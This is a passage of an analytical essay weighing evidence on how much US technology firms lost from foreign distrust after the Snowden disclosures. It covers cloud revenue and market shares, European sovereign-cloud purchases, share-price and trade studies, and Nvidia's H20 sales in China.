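Qualcomm, which makes chips for mobile phones, is unusual because its chief executive himself blamed the disclosures. The two lists differ on its sales. Kehl and colleagues wrote that sales were down in China. ITIF, citing a Wall Street Journal interview from November 2013, wrote that Qualcomm expected sales to keep growing but that the revelations were hurting its business. Both can be true only if "down" means lower than sales would have been without the disclosures, and neither list gives a figure for that. Days after the interview, Qualcomm disclosed that Chinese authorities were investigating whether it had broken competition law, so the disclosures were not its only difficulty with the government.

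ServInt, a web host in Virginia, reported that foreign customers had fallen from about 60% of its business to 30% in the year after the leaks. Kehl and colleagues described this as a decline of "as much as half" in foreign clients, but a change in share doesn't show that. If ServInt's American business stayed the same size, its foreign business must have shrunk by about 71%. The share would also have fallen to 30% if its foreign business stayed the same and its American business grew to three and a half times its former size. ServInt blamed the disclosures, so it presumably did lose foreign customers, but we can't calculate how many from the two percentages alone.

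Foreign rivals' gains are a possible check on the reported losses, since customers who left American firms would have needed other suppliers. Runbox, a Norwegian email company, reported 34% more customers in the year after the leaks, and the Finnish firm F-Secure signed up a million users for its online storage in nine months. Both advertised their privacy. These are small companies or consumer services, so their growth may have brought in very little money. Some worried customers also chose American companies that promised better protection. Silent Circle, an American provider of encrypted communications, reported a 400% rise in revenue, although it shut down its email service because it feared government demands.

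New America also counted money that companies spent to keep their customers. It reported that IBM was spending more than a billion dollars on data centres abroad to reassure foreign customers. IBM had committed $1.2 billion to new data centres, but it presented them to investors as an expansion of its cloud business into every major region. It needed centres near its customers anyway, for speed and capacity. Only the spending that IBM would not otherwise have made is a cost of distrust, and it reduces profit without reducing sales.

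### Which losses the evidence supports

The table sorts the main entries by how well the evidence connects them to fear of surveillance. The IBM figure is an estimate, based on the two methods described above, of the company's entire fall in Chinese revenue over three quarters compared with a year earlier.

| Company | Reported loss | Who blamed surveillance | Connection to distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
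| Verizon | German government contract, value not given | The customer, as one reason | Well attributed |
| Qualcomm | No figure | Its chief executive | Partly attributed |
| ServInt | Foreign share of business down 30 percentage points | The company | Partly attributed |
| Boeing | Contract worth $4.5 billion | An anonymous official and a former one | Partly attributed |
| IBM | $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion | Outside commentators and a shareholder | Partly attributed |
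| Salesforce | One German insurer, value not given | ITIF, from a press report | Partly attributed |
| Salesforce | $124 million | ITIF | Unsupported |

The loss most clearly attributed to surveillance has no dollar figure. Of the two largest amounts, Boeing's is linked to surveillance by an anonymous remark, and IBM's comes from a decline that the company explained differently. Even if surveillance had caused both losses in full, they would total at most $5.8 billion. Adding the highest estimate for Cisco's lost orders in China brings the total to about $7.1 billion, a fifth of the $35 billion that ITIF expected the industry's losses to exceed. Boeing's loss should not count toward a technology industry total anyway, because it involved fighter jets.

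Both lists certainly missed some losses. A New York Times article that Kehl and colleagues cite reported that foreign customers were leaving American firms off requests for proposals that would once have included them.

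## US cloud providers' revenue and market share since 2013

If unreported losses like these were common, they should have reduced American firms' revenue and market share. This is easiest to check for cloud computing, because actual figures now exist for the years that Castro and Forrester forecast.

### The cloud market in 2016

Castro's figure of $207.0 billion for the world market in 2016 was about 1% below the $209.2 billion that Gartner (2017) estimated in February 2017. Gartner raised its estimate to $219.6 billion that October, mainly because companies had bought far more online software than it had thought.

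Without advertising, the total was $129.3 billion. Customers spent $82.6 billion of this on rented software, computing power, storage and developers' tools. They spent another $39.6 billion on business processes such as payroll, and $7.1 billion on managing and securing cloud systems.

Other research firms defined the market differently. IDC forecast a market of $122.5 billion for 2017, up 24.4% from the year before, according to CIO Dive. That implies about $98 billion for 2016, less than half of Gartner's total. Even Gartner's figures for a single segment vary. Gartner (2017) put the 2016 market for rented computing power and storage at $22.1 billion in September 2017, a Gartner table a month later put it at $25.4 billion, and Gartner (2018) put it at $18.2 billion. A loss of a few billion dollars could easily go undetected in figures that vary this much.

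### Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud revenue

Company accounts are more precise. The figures for Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest provider, come from Amazon's annual reports. Those for Microsoft's "commercial cloud", which includes Azure and the business version of Office 365, come from its annual filings, as compiled by GeekWire. All figures are worldwide revenue in billions of dollars.

| | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
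|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $3.1 | $4.6 | $7.9 | $12.2 |
| Microsoft commercial cloud (year to June) | $1.3 | $2.8 | $5.8 | $9.5 |

Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses together had $21.7 billion in revenue in 2016, including US sales. Castro's low estimate of the foreign loss that year, $11.4 billion, is more than half that revenue, and his high estimate, $22.8 billion, exceeds it. His estimates covered a much broader market than these two firms, so the comparison doesn't refute him. But if customers did withhold that much money, either Amazon and Microsoft would otherwise have been far larger, or most of the loss fell on other companies.

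Microsoft's cloud revenue grew by 115% in the year to June 2014, the first full year after the PRISM stories, compared with 86% the year before. AWS grew by about 49% in 2014 and 70% in 2015. Amazon had cut its prices steeply in spring 2014 in a price war with Google and so earned less from each customer, which means the slower growth that year isn't clear evidence that the disclosures hurt AWS. In April 2015 Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chief executive, called AWS a "$5 billion business" that was still accelerating, according to Amazon (2015). Its growth reached 82% in the second quarter of that year, according to Nextgov's *Amazon Web Services Is Now an $8 Billion-a-Year Cloud-Computing Machine* (2016).

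Growth this fast can hide a substantial loss. Suppose that Microsoft's cloud revenue in the year to June 2014 would have been 5% higher without Snowden's disclosures. It would then have grown by 126% instead of 115%, and no outsider could have known that revenue was missing. Neither company's figures separate American customers from foreign ones, so growth in American sales could also have hidden the loss of foreign customers.

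Revenue has since grown so much that it is almost useless as evidence about 2013. AWS's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was $46 billion, nearly four times its total for 2016, according to Haranas's *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (2026). Microsoft reported more than $214 billion in cloud revenue for the year to June 2026, though it now counts more products as cloud. Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026) attributes the recent acceleration mainly to generative AI.

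Amazon's share of the world market for cloud infrastructure fell from 29% to 26% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Distrust of American firms is unlikely to be the reason, because Google, which is subject to the same surveillance law, gained 3 percentage points.

### Shares of the European market

Market shares in Europe are a better test, since European firms were the obvious alternative for customers who feared the NSA. The usual source is Synergy Research Group, an American market research firm that tracks cloud infrastructure (computing power, storage, developers' platforms, and private clouds that a provider hosts for one customer). Its *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) reports that European providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has barely changed since. Amazon, Microsoft and Google now hold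 70%, and smaller American and Asian firms hold the rest.

The European cloud market grew sixfold between 2017 and 2024, to €61 billion. European providers more than tripled their revenue there, but American firms grew much faster, which is the opposite of what Castro expected.

Castro forecast that American firms would hold 65% of the foreign market in 2016 in his low case and 55% in his high case, compared with 75% had there been no disclosures. In 2017, firms from outside Europe held 71% of the European market. Asian firms sold so little in Europe that they are unlikely to have held the 6% that would have left American firms with only 65%. The American share there was therefore probably above Castro's low case and a little below 75%. His forecast could have been more accurate elsewhere, because it covered every country outside the United States, including China, where American cloud firms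 were weak for other reasons.

The biggest weakness of Synergy's series is that it starts in 2017, and without a figure for 2012, nobody can compare European providers' share before and after the Snowden disclosures. If they had 35% in 2012, they lost share throughout, but if they had 25%, they gained some after the disclosures and then lost it again.

Synergy has also revised its estimates. In 2021 it put European providers' share at 27% for the beginning of 2017, according to Digitalisation World's *European cloud providers double in size but lose market share*. A later release gave a low of 13%, according to TechRadar's *European cloud market is being dominated by three big players*, but the 2025 release no longer shows a share below about 15%. The EU Institute for Security Studies' *Technical is political* (2025) gives the 2017 share as 27% in a chart and 22% in the text.

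No newer estimate had replaced the 15% by the summer of 2026. Copenhagen Economics' *Cloud Computing Sector in Europe* (2026), a study that AWS paid for, still relied on it, while warning that Synergy does not disclose its data or method and appears to leave out rented software. The study also collected European providers' own accounts. It found that SAP's cloud revenue grew by an average of 29% a year between 2022 and 2025, while OVHcloud's grew by 11%. The whole European market grew by about 25% a year, on a broader definition than Synergy's. Apart from SAP and a few very young firms, the European providers in the study grew more slowly than that, so there is little sign of a general move towards them. (Their accounts cover sales worldwide, so the comparison is approximate.)

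### The largest loss the share figures allow

American firms may have won customers in Europe after 2017 because their services were cheaper and better. They might have won the same customers sooner without that distrust. Attributing the whole delay to distrust gives a rough upper limit on the loss.

Assume that, without the disclosures, American firms would already have reached in 2016 the position they reached only in 2022. European providers would then have held 15% of their home market instead of 29%, a difference of 14 percentage points. Assume also that American firms lost the same 14 points in every other foreign country, and in every kind of cloud service except advertising. Gartner's 2012 forecast placed 41% of the 2016 market outside North America. Applying that proportion to the $129.3 billion that customers actually spent on services other than advertising gives a foreign market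 of about $53 billion, so:

largest loss in 2016 = $53 billion × 14% = $7.4 billion

This is about two thirds of Castro's low estimate for the year and one third of his high one, so his dollar figures look too high even on an assumption chosen to favour them. His percentages are harder to rule out, because a loss of 10 to 20 percentage points in a $53 billion market would be $5.3 billion to $10.6 billion, a range that includes $7.4 billion.

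But the assumption is extreme. In 2016 Amazon had not yet opened its data centres in Paris or Stockholm, and many large companies had barely begun moving to the cloud, so American firms could not have won all their 2022 customers by then. A delay of one year is more believable. European providers' share fell by an average of 2.8 points a year between 2017 and 2022, and 2.8% of $53 billion is about $1.5 billion. That is about 4% of what American firms would have earned abroad from these services in 2016, if their share everywhere was the same as in Europe.

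Forrester later estimated that American cloud firms would lose just over $500 million in the three years to 2016. One percentage point of the foreign market was worth about $530 million in 2016 alone. Synergy has revised its own figures by about 2 points, so they are too imprecise to show whether a loss as small as Forrester's estimate occurred.

Cloud revenue figures can be used to check part of Forrester's earlier worst-case estimate of $180 billion in losses. That estimate included $35 billion in losses by 2016 for cloud providers outside the United States. European providers earned only about €3 billion from cloud infrastructure in Europe in 2017. Even allowing for software and for revenue from other continents, European and Asian providers were probably too small to have lost $35 billion. Cloud figures can neither confirm nor refute Forrester's later estimate that American outsourcers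 would lose $46.5 billion.

Actual losses could exceed $7.4 billion, because market shares don't count customers who bought from no cloud provider. If a hospital kept its records on its own machines for fear of the NSA, American firms lost a possible sale, but no European firm gained one. If such decisions made the foreign market 5% smaller than it would have been, American firms lost about another $2 billion in 2016 with no change in their share.

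### Costs that don't appear in sales

American firms also spent money to keep foreign customers, with the largest sums going into data centres. Synergy put their investment in Europe at about €10 billion a quarter in 2025, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had more than 140 very large data centres there, according to Mobile Europe's *European cloud providers tread water in growing market*. They would have built most of these anyway, because demand was growing and nearby data centres respond faster. But if only 1% of the investment was purely to reassure customers, that would be €400 million a year.

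Microsoft's German cloud is a rare case of a service clearly meant to protect customers' data from American surveillance. Microsoft announced it in 2015 and gave control of the data to a trustee, Deutsche Telekom's subsidiary T-Systems, so that Microsoft's staff could not access it without permission. The service cost more than Microsoft's ordinary cloud and lacked some of its features. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers in 2018, two years after opening the service, and closed it in 2021. German customers had been among the most worried about American surveillance, but too few were willing to pay for this much protection.

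Encryption costs are harder to estimate. Customers worldwide spent $7.1 billion on managing and securing cloud systems in 2016, but that total is far too high to use because it includes ordinary administration and protection against criminals.

In June 2013, Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained that Facebook was sending his data to a country where the NSA could read it. His case led the EU's Court of Justice to strike down Safe Harbor, a data-transfer agreement from 2000, in October 2015. The EU and the United States replaced it with Privacy Shield in 2016, but the court struck that down too in July 2020. More than 5,300 companies had signed up to Privacy Shield, and most had to rewrite their contracts and check whether American surveillance law undermined them.

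Nobody has published a reliable total for the cost of this work. If each company spent an illustrative $50,000, the second ruling would have cost them about $265 million. European companies that sent data to American suppliers had to do similar work, so customers bore some of the expense. By far the largest known cost is the €1.2 billion fine that the Irish data protection authority imposed on Facebook's owner, Meta, in May 2023 for continuing to transfer Europeans' data to the United States. Meta appealed. The fine is more than twice the cloud revenue that Forrester expected all American providers to lose by 2016.

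### The move to "sovereign" clouds in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, after Donald Trump returned to the White House, Europeans again began to talk seriously about leaving American providers. They now speak of "sovereign" clouds, meaning services that a foreign government cannot switch off or read data from. This is a second chance, after the Snowden leaks, to see whether customers who say they distrust American providers spend their money elsewhere.

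Customers' stated intentions to move away from US cloud providers are as strong as they were in 2013. In a 2025 Gartner survey, 61% of technology chiefs in Western Europe expected geopolitics to make them rely more on local or regional cloud providers. Gartner (2026) forecast that European spending on sovereign cloud infrastructure would rise from $6.9 billion in 2025 to $12.6 billion in 2026 and $23.1 billion in 2027. It expected customers to move 20% of their current workloads from global to local providers.

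Even if this forecast is right, much of the money may still go to American firms. Gartner expects 80% of sovereign spending to come from new projects or from systems that are not yet in any cloud, so this spending need not reduce what customers already pay Amazon or Microsoft. Gartner also counts $16.4 billion of sovereign spending in North America in 2026, which can hardly come from customers avoiding American suppliers. American firms now sell a growing number of sovereign services themselves to reassure European customers, according to Journal du Net's *Comparatif : que valent les clouds dits souverains des hyperscalers ?* (2026).

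The known purchases are much smaller than the forecasts. In April 2026 the European Commission awarded sovereign cloud contracts worth up to €180 million over six years to four groups of European companies. The same month, the Dutch government signed a framework agreement with StackIT, which is owned by Lidl's German parent company. These awards are reported in *欧洲加速摆脱美国云服务依赖* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Denmark's state railway, Swiss federal bodies and German public broadcasters have also put sovereignty requirements into their tenders, but these show only intent until the contracts are awarded.

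The Commission's contracts are worth at most €30 million a year, while American cloud firms invest €180 million in Europe in less than two days. One of the four winning groups uses S3NS, a joint venture between the French company Thales and Google Cloud, so some of the money will probably go to Google.

A few customers have left. In October 2025 the German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving more than 40,000 official mailboxes from Microsoft's software to open-source programs, and it expected to save over €15 million in licence fees in 2026. That is a measurable loss for Microsoft, but the state had planned the change before Trump returned to office and wanted to save money as well as become more independent. The International Criminal Court chose a German open-source package to replace Microsoft's office software. The court's chief prosecutor had lost access to his Microsoft email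 after the United States sanctioned him, though Microsoft denied that it had ever stopped serving the court.

The court's experience shows how customers' fears have changed since 2013. Most customers then worried about spying, which encryption could prevent, but encryption does not help if the US government orders the provider to cut off the service. Markus Noga, chief technology officer of the German cloud company IONOS, told Reuters that the real value of a sovereign service is that customers need not fear someone shutting it down at the press of a button. IONOS sells such services, so Noga has an interest in the argument, but Google Cloud also reported that public bodies now ask about operational independence, control of encryption keys and how they could switch providers.

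The Dutch research institute Clingendael argued in *From Common Worries to Digital Commons* (2026) that American sovereign cloud services leave Europe's main worries about confidentiality and continuity of service unresolved. A European data centre and European staff may not be enough to protect the customer from an order from Washington if the parent company remains American.

Governments are also doing more to direct spending than they did after Snowden. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which would set common sovereignty conditions for public purchases. Members of the European Parliament want public bodies to buy more European services, according to Euronews' *Can Europe's tech firms replace the US giants?* (2026). If these rules pass, American firms could lose contracts even with officials who trust them. The rules stem partly from fear of a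 cut-off and partly from an older wish to build a European cloud industry. Recent outages have also given customers a reason to spread their business among suppliers.

None of this had visibly reduced American revenue by late 2026, but a loss could easily go unseen in the available accounts. The German trade magazine speicherguide.de pointed out in *US-Infrastruktur boomt* (2026) that American suppliers of storage and infrastructure rarely publish usable figures for Europe, and that the AI boom can hide a shift there. The amounts involved are also still small relative to the market. Synergy expected European cloud infrastructure revenue to grow by about 24% in 2025, to roughly €76 billion. European providers would need about 25 contracts as large as the Commission's to gain one percentage point of that market.

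## Studies of share prices and exports

A statistical study might detect losses that are too small or too gradual to see in company accounts. Researchers have looked for such losses in the share prices of companies named in Snowden's documents. Others have studied whether a country exports less to places where people dislike its government.

### How an event study works

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so shares of the companies on the PRISM slides should have fallen if investors expected the disclosures to drive customers away. Kloc's *Did the stock market punish tech companies for PRISM?* shows that they rose on 7 June 2013, the first trading day after the story. Two weeks later Facebook was up almost 7% and Google 2%, while the other listed companies were down, AOL by 9%. These changes mean little by themselves, because the whole American market rose on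 7 June and then fell over the following two weeks.

An event study removes the market's movement. The researcher uses several months of earlier prices to work out how a share normally moves with the market, predicts its return on the day of the news, and subtracts that from what happened:

abnormal return = actual return − predicted return

Suppose a share usually moves 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. If the market rises 1% on the day of a story, the predicted return is 1.2%. If the share gains only 0.7%, its abnormal return is −0.5%. A single share's return can differ from the prediction by that much for many reasons, so the researcher averages over many events and hopes that causes unrelated to them cancel out.

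Sinanaj, Cziesla and colleagues (2015) did this in *NSA Revelations of Privacy Breaches* for 27 disclosures that five newspapers published between June 2013 and March 2014. Each disclosure is one company named in one story, and 18 of the 27 concern American firms. The table shows the average measured results. The p-value is the probability of a fall at least as large as the running total if the disclosures had no effect.

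| Day | Average abnormal return | Running total | p-value of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day before the news | −0.25% | −0.25% | 0.164 |
| Day of the news | −0.27% | −0.52% | 0.037 |
| Day after | +0.12% | −0.40% | 0.170 |

The total of −0.52% by the end of the event day was statistically significant at the 5% level. A day later it had shrunk to −0.40% and was no longer significant. Sinanaj and colleagues concluded that the disclosures briefly hurt investors' confidence, and suggested that prices recovered because the companies denied cooperating with the NSA.

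### Problems with the share-price result

Almost half of the −0.52% comes from the day before the news, and the fall on the event day alone is not significant. Sinanaj and colleagues thought that information might have leaked early or time zones might have blurred the dates. They used a one-tailed test, which ignores the possibility that the disclosures raised share prices. A two-tailed test would double the p-value to 0.074, above the 5% threshold.

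Sinanaj and colleagues used the wrong event day for the most important story, the PRISM reports. They chose 6 June for AOL, Apple, Facebook, Microsoft and Yahoo, but the reports appeared that night, after American markets had closed, according to *NSA spying scandal* (Bradley, 2013). For these five of the 27 events, the −0.52% therefore covers two days on which investors had not yet heard of PRISM. Investors could first react on 7 June, which the study counts as the day after the event.

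The 27 events also fall on only 12 dates. Six of the events, including those for Cisco and Hewlett-Packard, fall on 30 December 2013, just after Der Spiegel described the NSA's hardware catalogue. Shares in the same industry tend to move together even after an adjustment for the market, so a bad day for hardware makers, whatever the cause, would count six times. The significance test treats all 27 events as independent. By a rough calculation, a correlation of 0.1 between shares with the same event date would be enough to raise the p-value above 0.05.

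The sample also mixes companies accused of helping the NSA with companies that intelligence agencies had spied on, such as Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, and the Belgian telecoms operator Belgacom. Investors in Petrobras might have worried about stolen secrets, but they were unlikely to worry that customers would refuse its oil for fear of surveillance. Samsung and Alcatel-Lucent, also in the sample, competed with American firms and could have gained from distrust of them.

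Huawei should not be in the sample because it has no share price. Its employees own it through a trade union body, and its shares do not trade on any exchange. Sinanaj and colleagues wrote that they had removed unlisted companies, but did not explain what price they used for Huawei. They also included LinkedIn twice within three months, although their rule required at least 150 trading days between events at the same company.

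The study is too small to show whether investors were concerned. Its three-day result is compatible with anything from a fall of 1.3% to a rise of almost 0.5%, and the range would be wider if the test allowed for shared dates.

### What half a percent is worth

A fall of 0.52% is still a lot of money for a large company. Cisco was worth roughly $120 billion at the end of 2013, so an average fall would have removed about $620 million from its value. That is a loss of expected profit. Cisco kept about 20 cents of profit from each dollar of revenue, so the loss corresponds to roughly $3 billion in sales over all future years and all countries. By comparison, Cisco lost at most about $1.3 billion in orders from China over eighteen months.

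Share prices fall as soon as investors expect losses, so a three-day window can capture losses that take years to happen, but only if investors foresee them. In June 2013 nobody knew which customers would leave when their contracts ended, and Castro expected most of the damage in 2016. If investors learned about lost customers gradually, prices would have adjusted on days outside the study's windows, such as when companies reported their results. Cisco's shares fell about 11% after its forecast in November 2013, roughly twenty times the average fall in the study, though most of the bad news that day had causes other than the Snowden disclosures.

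Investors may also have reacted less to each new story. They had almost seven months to lower their expectations for American technology firms before Der Spiegel published the catalogue, so even a serious disclosure might have moved prices very little.

### Exports and approval of foreign leaders

Exports measure lost sales more directly than share prices do. In *Agent Orange*, the economist Andrew Rose (2019) studied whether countries buy less from countries whose leaders they dislike. He used an annual Gallup poll that asks people in up to 157 countries whether they approve of the leadership of China, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States. His data run from 2006 to 2017, so they cover the period of the Snowden disclosures, but he was interested in the effect of Donald Trump's unpopularity.

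Rose used a gravity model, the standard tool for explaining trade between two countries. Its name comes from the observation that large economies trade more with each other and distant ones trade less. He added approval to the usual list of influences:

log of exports = 0.91 × net approval + effects of distance, language, borders, trade agreements and colonial ties + exporter-year effect + importer-year effect

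Net approval is the share of people who approve minus the share who disapprove, so it runs from −1 to 1. The exporter-year effect controls for everything that changed American sales to all countries in a given year, such as a strong dollar, and the importer-year effect does the same for each buyer. The remaining comparison is between buyers. The United States and the other exporters each sold more than the model would predict to countries that liked their leaders. In *Trump and Trade*, Rose reports a standard error of 0.20 for the 0.91 estimate, so the link is very unlikely to be chance.

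The size of the effect is unclear, because Rose's descriptions of it do not agree. In *Agent Orange* he wrote that a 1% increase in approval raises exports by about two thirds of a percent. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, he wrote that a 1-percentage-point increase in net approval raises exports by about one hundredth of a percent.

Units explain only a little of this difference. Suppose approval rises from 40% to 40.5% and disapproval falls by half a point, so net approval rises by 1 percentage point. Approval has grown by 1.25% of its original level, and exports would rise by two thirds of that, or about 0.8%. The coefficient of 0.91 gives nearly the same answer, 0.9%, while the Cato figure is about 90 times smaller.

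The cause seems to be an arithmetic error, visible in VoxEU's *Losing soft power lowers exports*. Net approval of American leadership fell by 24 percentage points between 2016 and 2017. Rose multiplied 0.24 by 0.91 and by American exports of $1.45 trillion, and gave the result as 0.22%, or $3.3 billion. But 0.24 × 0.91 is about 0.22, or 22%, so the full product is about $317 billion. Because the model uses logarithms, the fall it implies is slightly smaller, about 20%, or $284 billion. The journal version, *Soft power and exports* (2019), still gives a loss of at least $3 billion.

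A similar study supports the larger reading of the coefficient. Chang, Fujii and Jin (2018), in *Does “America First” Help America?*, used a BBC poll on whether each country has a mainly positive influence in the world. They interpreted their coefficient of 0.884 as a 0.884% increase in trade for each percentage point.

The corrected loss is not believable either. American goods exports grew by more than 6% in 2017. If Trump's unpopularity had cut them by 20%, then without it they would have grown by about a third that year.

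### Why the estimate does not carry over to the disclosures

Rose estimated the effect by comparing buyers but then applied it to a fall in approval across most of the world. This is a problem because his exporter-year effect removes any change common to all buyers. Rose made this point himself in *Like Me, Buy Me* (2016), an earlier study using the BBC poll, where he noted that the model removes any boost to American sales from Barack Obama's election. It would also remove any loss that the Snowden disclosures caused everywhere at once. Only differences between buyers would remain, for instance if Germans had turned away from American products more than Indians had.

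Even those differences may have another explanation. Countries with old friendships tend both to like each other and to trade more, and people may think well of a country because they already buy its products. In the 2016 study, Rose tested for lasting ties by giving each pair of countries its own baseline, so that only changes over time counted. The coefficient for net opinion fell from 0.80 to 0.04 (standard error 0.11), making it statistically indistinguishable from zero. At that estimate, a 24-point fall in net opinion would reduce exports by about 1%, with a margin of error from a 6% loss to a 4% gain. Rose wrote that the result made him "nervous about making any strong claims".

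Didier (2019), in *Soft power and exporters behavior in international trade*, also gave each pair of countries its own baseline and found little effect on manufactured goods. In some results, a better image was even associated with slightly fewer exporters. His data did not include the United States as an exporter, and the BBC results for manufactured goods covered only Iran, Pakistan and South Africa, so his findings are weak evidence about American technology.

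Chang and colleagues tried to account for lasting ties by studying yearly changes in opinion, and still found a substantial effect. After allowing for the way trade adjusts around the world, they estimated that Trump's campaign might have reduced US exports by as much as 3%. They also cite an estimate that American trade with France fell by about 9% in 2003, when the two governments quarrelled over the Iraq war. One study of the American boycott of French wine that year found that sales were 13% lower over six months, while another found no effect after accounting for the season and for a decline that had begun earlier. Political anger can therefore reduce trade, but estimates of the loss depend heavily on what trade is assumed to have been without it, as they do for Cisco and IBM.

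Approval of a country's leaders is a poor measure of trust in its technology. A hospital manager's opinion of the American president may have little to do with whether she thinks an American server is safe from the NSA. Cisco's German orders grew despite the anger there. Most of the people Gallup interviews also have no part in choosing routers.

The poll results conflict even on general goodwill. Net approval of American leadership in Mexico fell by more than 60 percentage points in 2017, according to Rose's Gallup data, while Chang and colleagues found in the BBC poll that Mexicans had a better view of the United States in early 2017 than in 2011. The polls cover different dates, and Gallup asked about a country's leaders while the BBC asked about its influence. Neither asked about backdoors in products.

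Rose's trade figures are also a poor measure of technology firms' losses. They cover all goods, including soybeans and aircraft, which buyers are unlikely to avoid for fear of surveillance, and they leave out services such as cloud computing.

### No direct estimate

No published study appears to directly measure the effect of the disclosures on American technology exports or foreign sales. When Brazil chose the Swedish fighter jet in December 2013, a writer at the Cato Institute hoped that someone would do a thorough empirical study, because there was only "anecdotal evidence" so far. The economist Catherine Tucker came fairly close with a study of how people's Google searches changed in the United States and its main trading partners. But according to Wittes, in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, she said her data could not show whether foreign users had also switched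 to other search engines or bought fewer Android phones. In 2022 Marthews and Tucker still described the effect of mass surveillance on competition between firms as less well understood than its effect on citizens.

A direct study could compare American exports of sensitive products, such as routers and servers, with American exports of tractors or other machinery to the same countries before and after June 2013. If router exports fell relative to tractor exports, and those from Germany or Japan did not, distrust would be a plausible cause. The researcher could then check whether the relative fall was larger in countries where the disclosures had caused more anger.

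The data would make this difficult because trade statistics assign a product to the country where it was made. Cisco relies on contract manufacturers in several countries, so many of its routers never appear as American exports. Even perfect figures would not separate the effect of distrust from the effect of China's policy of replacing foreign products with domestic ones.

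## Nvidia's and Micron's sales in China after security accusations

More recently, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees the internet and data security, publicly called two American companies' hardware a security risk. In May 2023 it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from the memory chip maker Micron. In July 2025 it summoned Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Both companies' later figures show some of what happened to their sales.

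Nvidia also lost sales in China because the US government restricted what it could sell there, a factor that mattered little for Cisco or IBM after 2013. Any estimate of what distrust cost Nvidia has to exclude these export-control losses.

### The US restriction on the H20

In October 2023 the United States tightened its limits on the chips that companies could export to China without a licence. The H20, which Nvidia made for China, stayed under those limits because it was a weaker version of the company's Hopper data centre chips. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 as well. Nvidia (2026) reported in a quarterly filing that it took a $4.5 billion charge as a result, for H20 inventory and for supplies it had already committed to buy.

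Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s earlier in the quarter that ended on 27 April. It told investors that it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion and would lose about $8.0 billion in sales the following quarter. Paoli (2025) reported in *Nvidia earnings beat Wall Street’s sky-high expectations* that the company sold no H20s to customers based in China between May and July.

The two amounts, the first Nvidia's estimate and the second its forecast, add up to $10.5 billion. The cause is unusually clear, because the second quarter ended four days before the CAC summoned Nvidia. The size is less certain, because Chinese customers may have been stocking up before an expected ban, which could make sales in early 2025 a poor guide to later demand. The $4.5 billion charge should not be added to the total. It is the cost of chips that Nvidia could not sell, and the $10.5 billion probably already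 includes the lost sales of many of them.

The restriction lasted about four months. In mid-July Nvidia said the US government had promised to grant licences, and the first ones followed in August. President Trump said the government would take 15% of the revenue.

### The summons and Nvidia's denial

The CAC summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the company announced that H20 sales would resume. It asked Nvidia to explain the "backdoor" risks in the H20 and to submit supporting documents. The CAC cited calls by members of Congress for exported advanced chips to carry tracking functions. It also said that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The CAC published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either function, and the location-verification bill was still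 before Congress.

Nvidia denied the same day that its chips had backdoors. In a longer reply a few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips had no kill switches and should never have them, because hackers could eventually use any hidden control that a government could use. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found flaws. He accepted features that the owner chooses to turn on, such as remote wiping on a phone.

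Reber makes a good argument against building such controls, but it could do little to reassure a Chinese official. A customer has no practical way to inspect every circuit and line of firmware in a chip, and Nvidia could not promise what Congress would require of its next product. Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The devices were separate from the chips and hidden in the servers or their packaging, so the report did not contradict Nvidia's denial, but it showed Chinese buyers that American agencies were still tampering with hardware in transit.

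In its filing, Nvidia says that draft American bills hurt its business without becoming law, because they led China's government to question the H20, "discouraging customers from purchasing our products." Nvidia opposes mandatory features, so it has an interest in blaming the proposals. But the CAC's statement independently supports the link, because it gave the proposals as at least part of the reason for the summons. Beijing might still have found another reason without them.

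### Official guidance and the sales that followed

Chinese officials privately told companies not to buy the H20, according to several press reports citing unnamed sources, but the CAC did not publicly ban it. Bloomberg reported on 12 August that the authorities had urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. Reuters reported that officials had asked Tencent, ByteDance and others why they needed H20s when they could buy from domestic suppliers. Within weeks Nvidia had told some of its suppliers to stop work on the chip. In September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China.

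Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors on 27 August 2025 that the company could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s between August and October if geopolitical obstacles cleared. Her estimate is roughly what Nvidia would have sold without those obstacles, though she wanted both governments to allow the sales. Actual sales were about $50 million, down 99% from the quarter when the United States had imposed its restriction. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* gives H20 revenue of about $60 million for the whole period under the August licences.

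Kress blamed geopolitical issues and stronger competition in China. Competition alone is unlikely to explain such a sudden fall, since Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers had been improving their products for years and could not have replaced Nvidia's supply in one summer.

The Chinese government already wanted companies to buy domestic AI chips before the CAC raised the backdoor allegation in July 2025. Bloomberg had reported in September 2024 that regulators were discouraging purchases of the H20, but customers still spent $4.6 billion on the chip in early 2025. This policy would have existed without the allegation, but it can't explain the collapse in sales that August, so officials must have pressed companies much harder after July.

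Other things had changed besides the allegation. The US restriction in April had shown that Washington could cut off deliveries overnight, which gave customers a reason to find another supplier even if they did not fear backdoors. Nvidia told shareholders that the mere possibility of more export controls had reduced demand. The Financial Times also reported that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had offended Chinese leaders by saying on television in July that the United States was not selling China its best chips and wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

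### The H200 and the stock in Hong Kong

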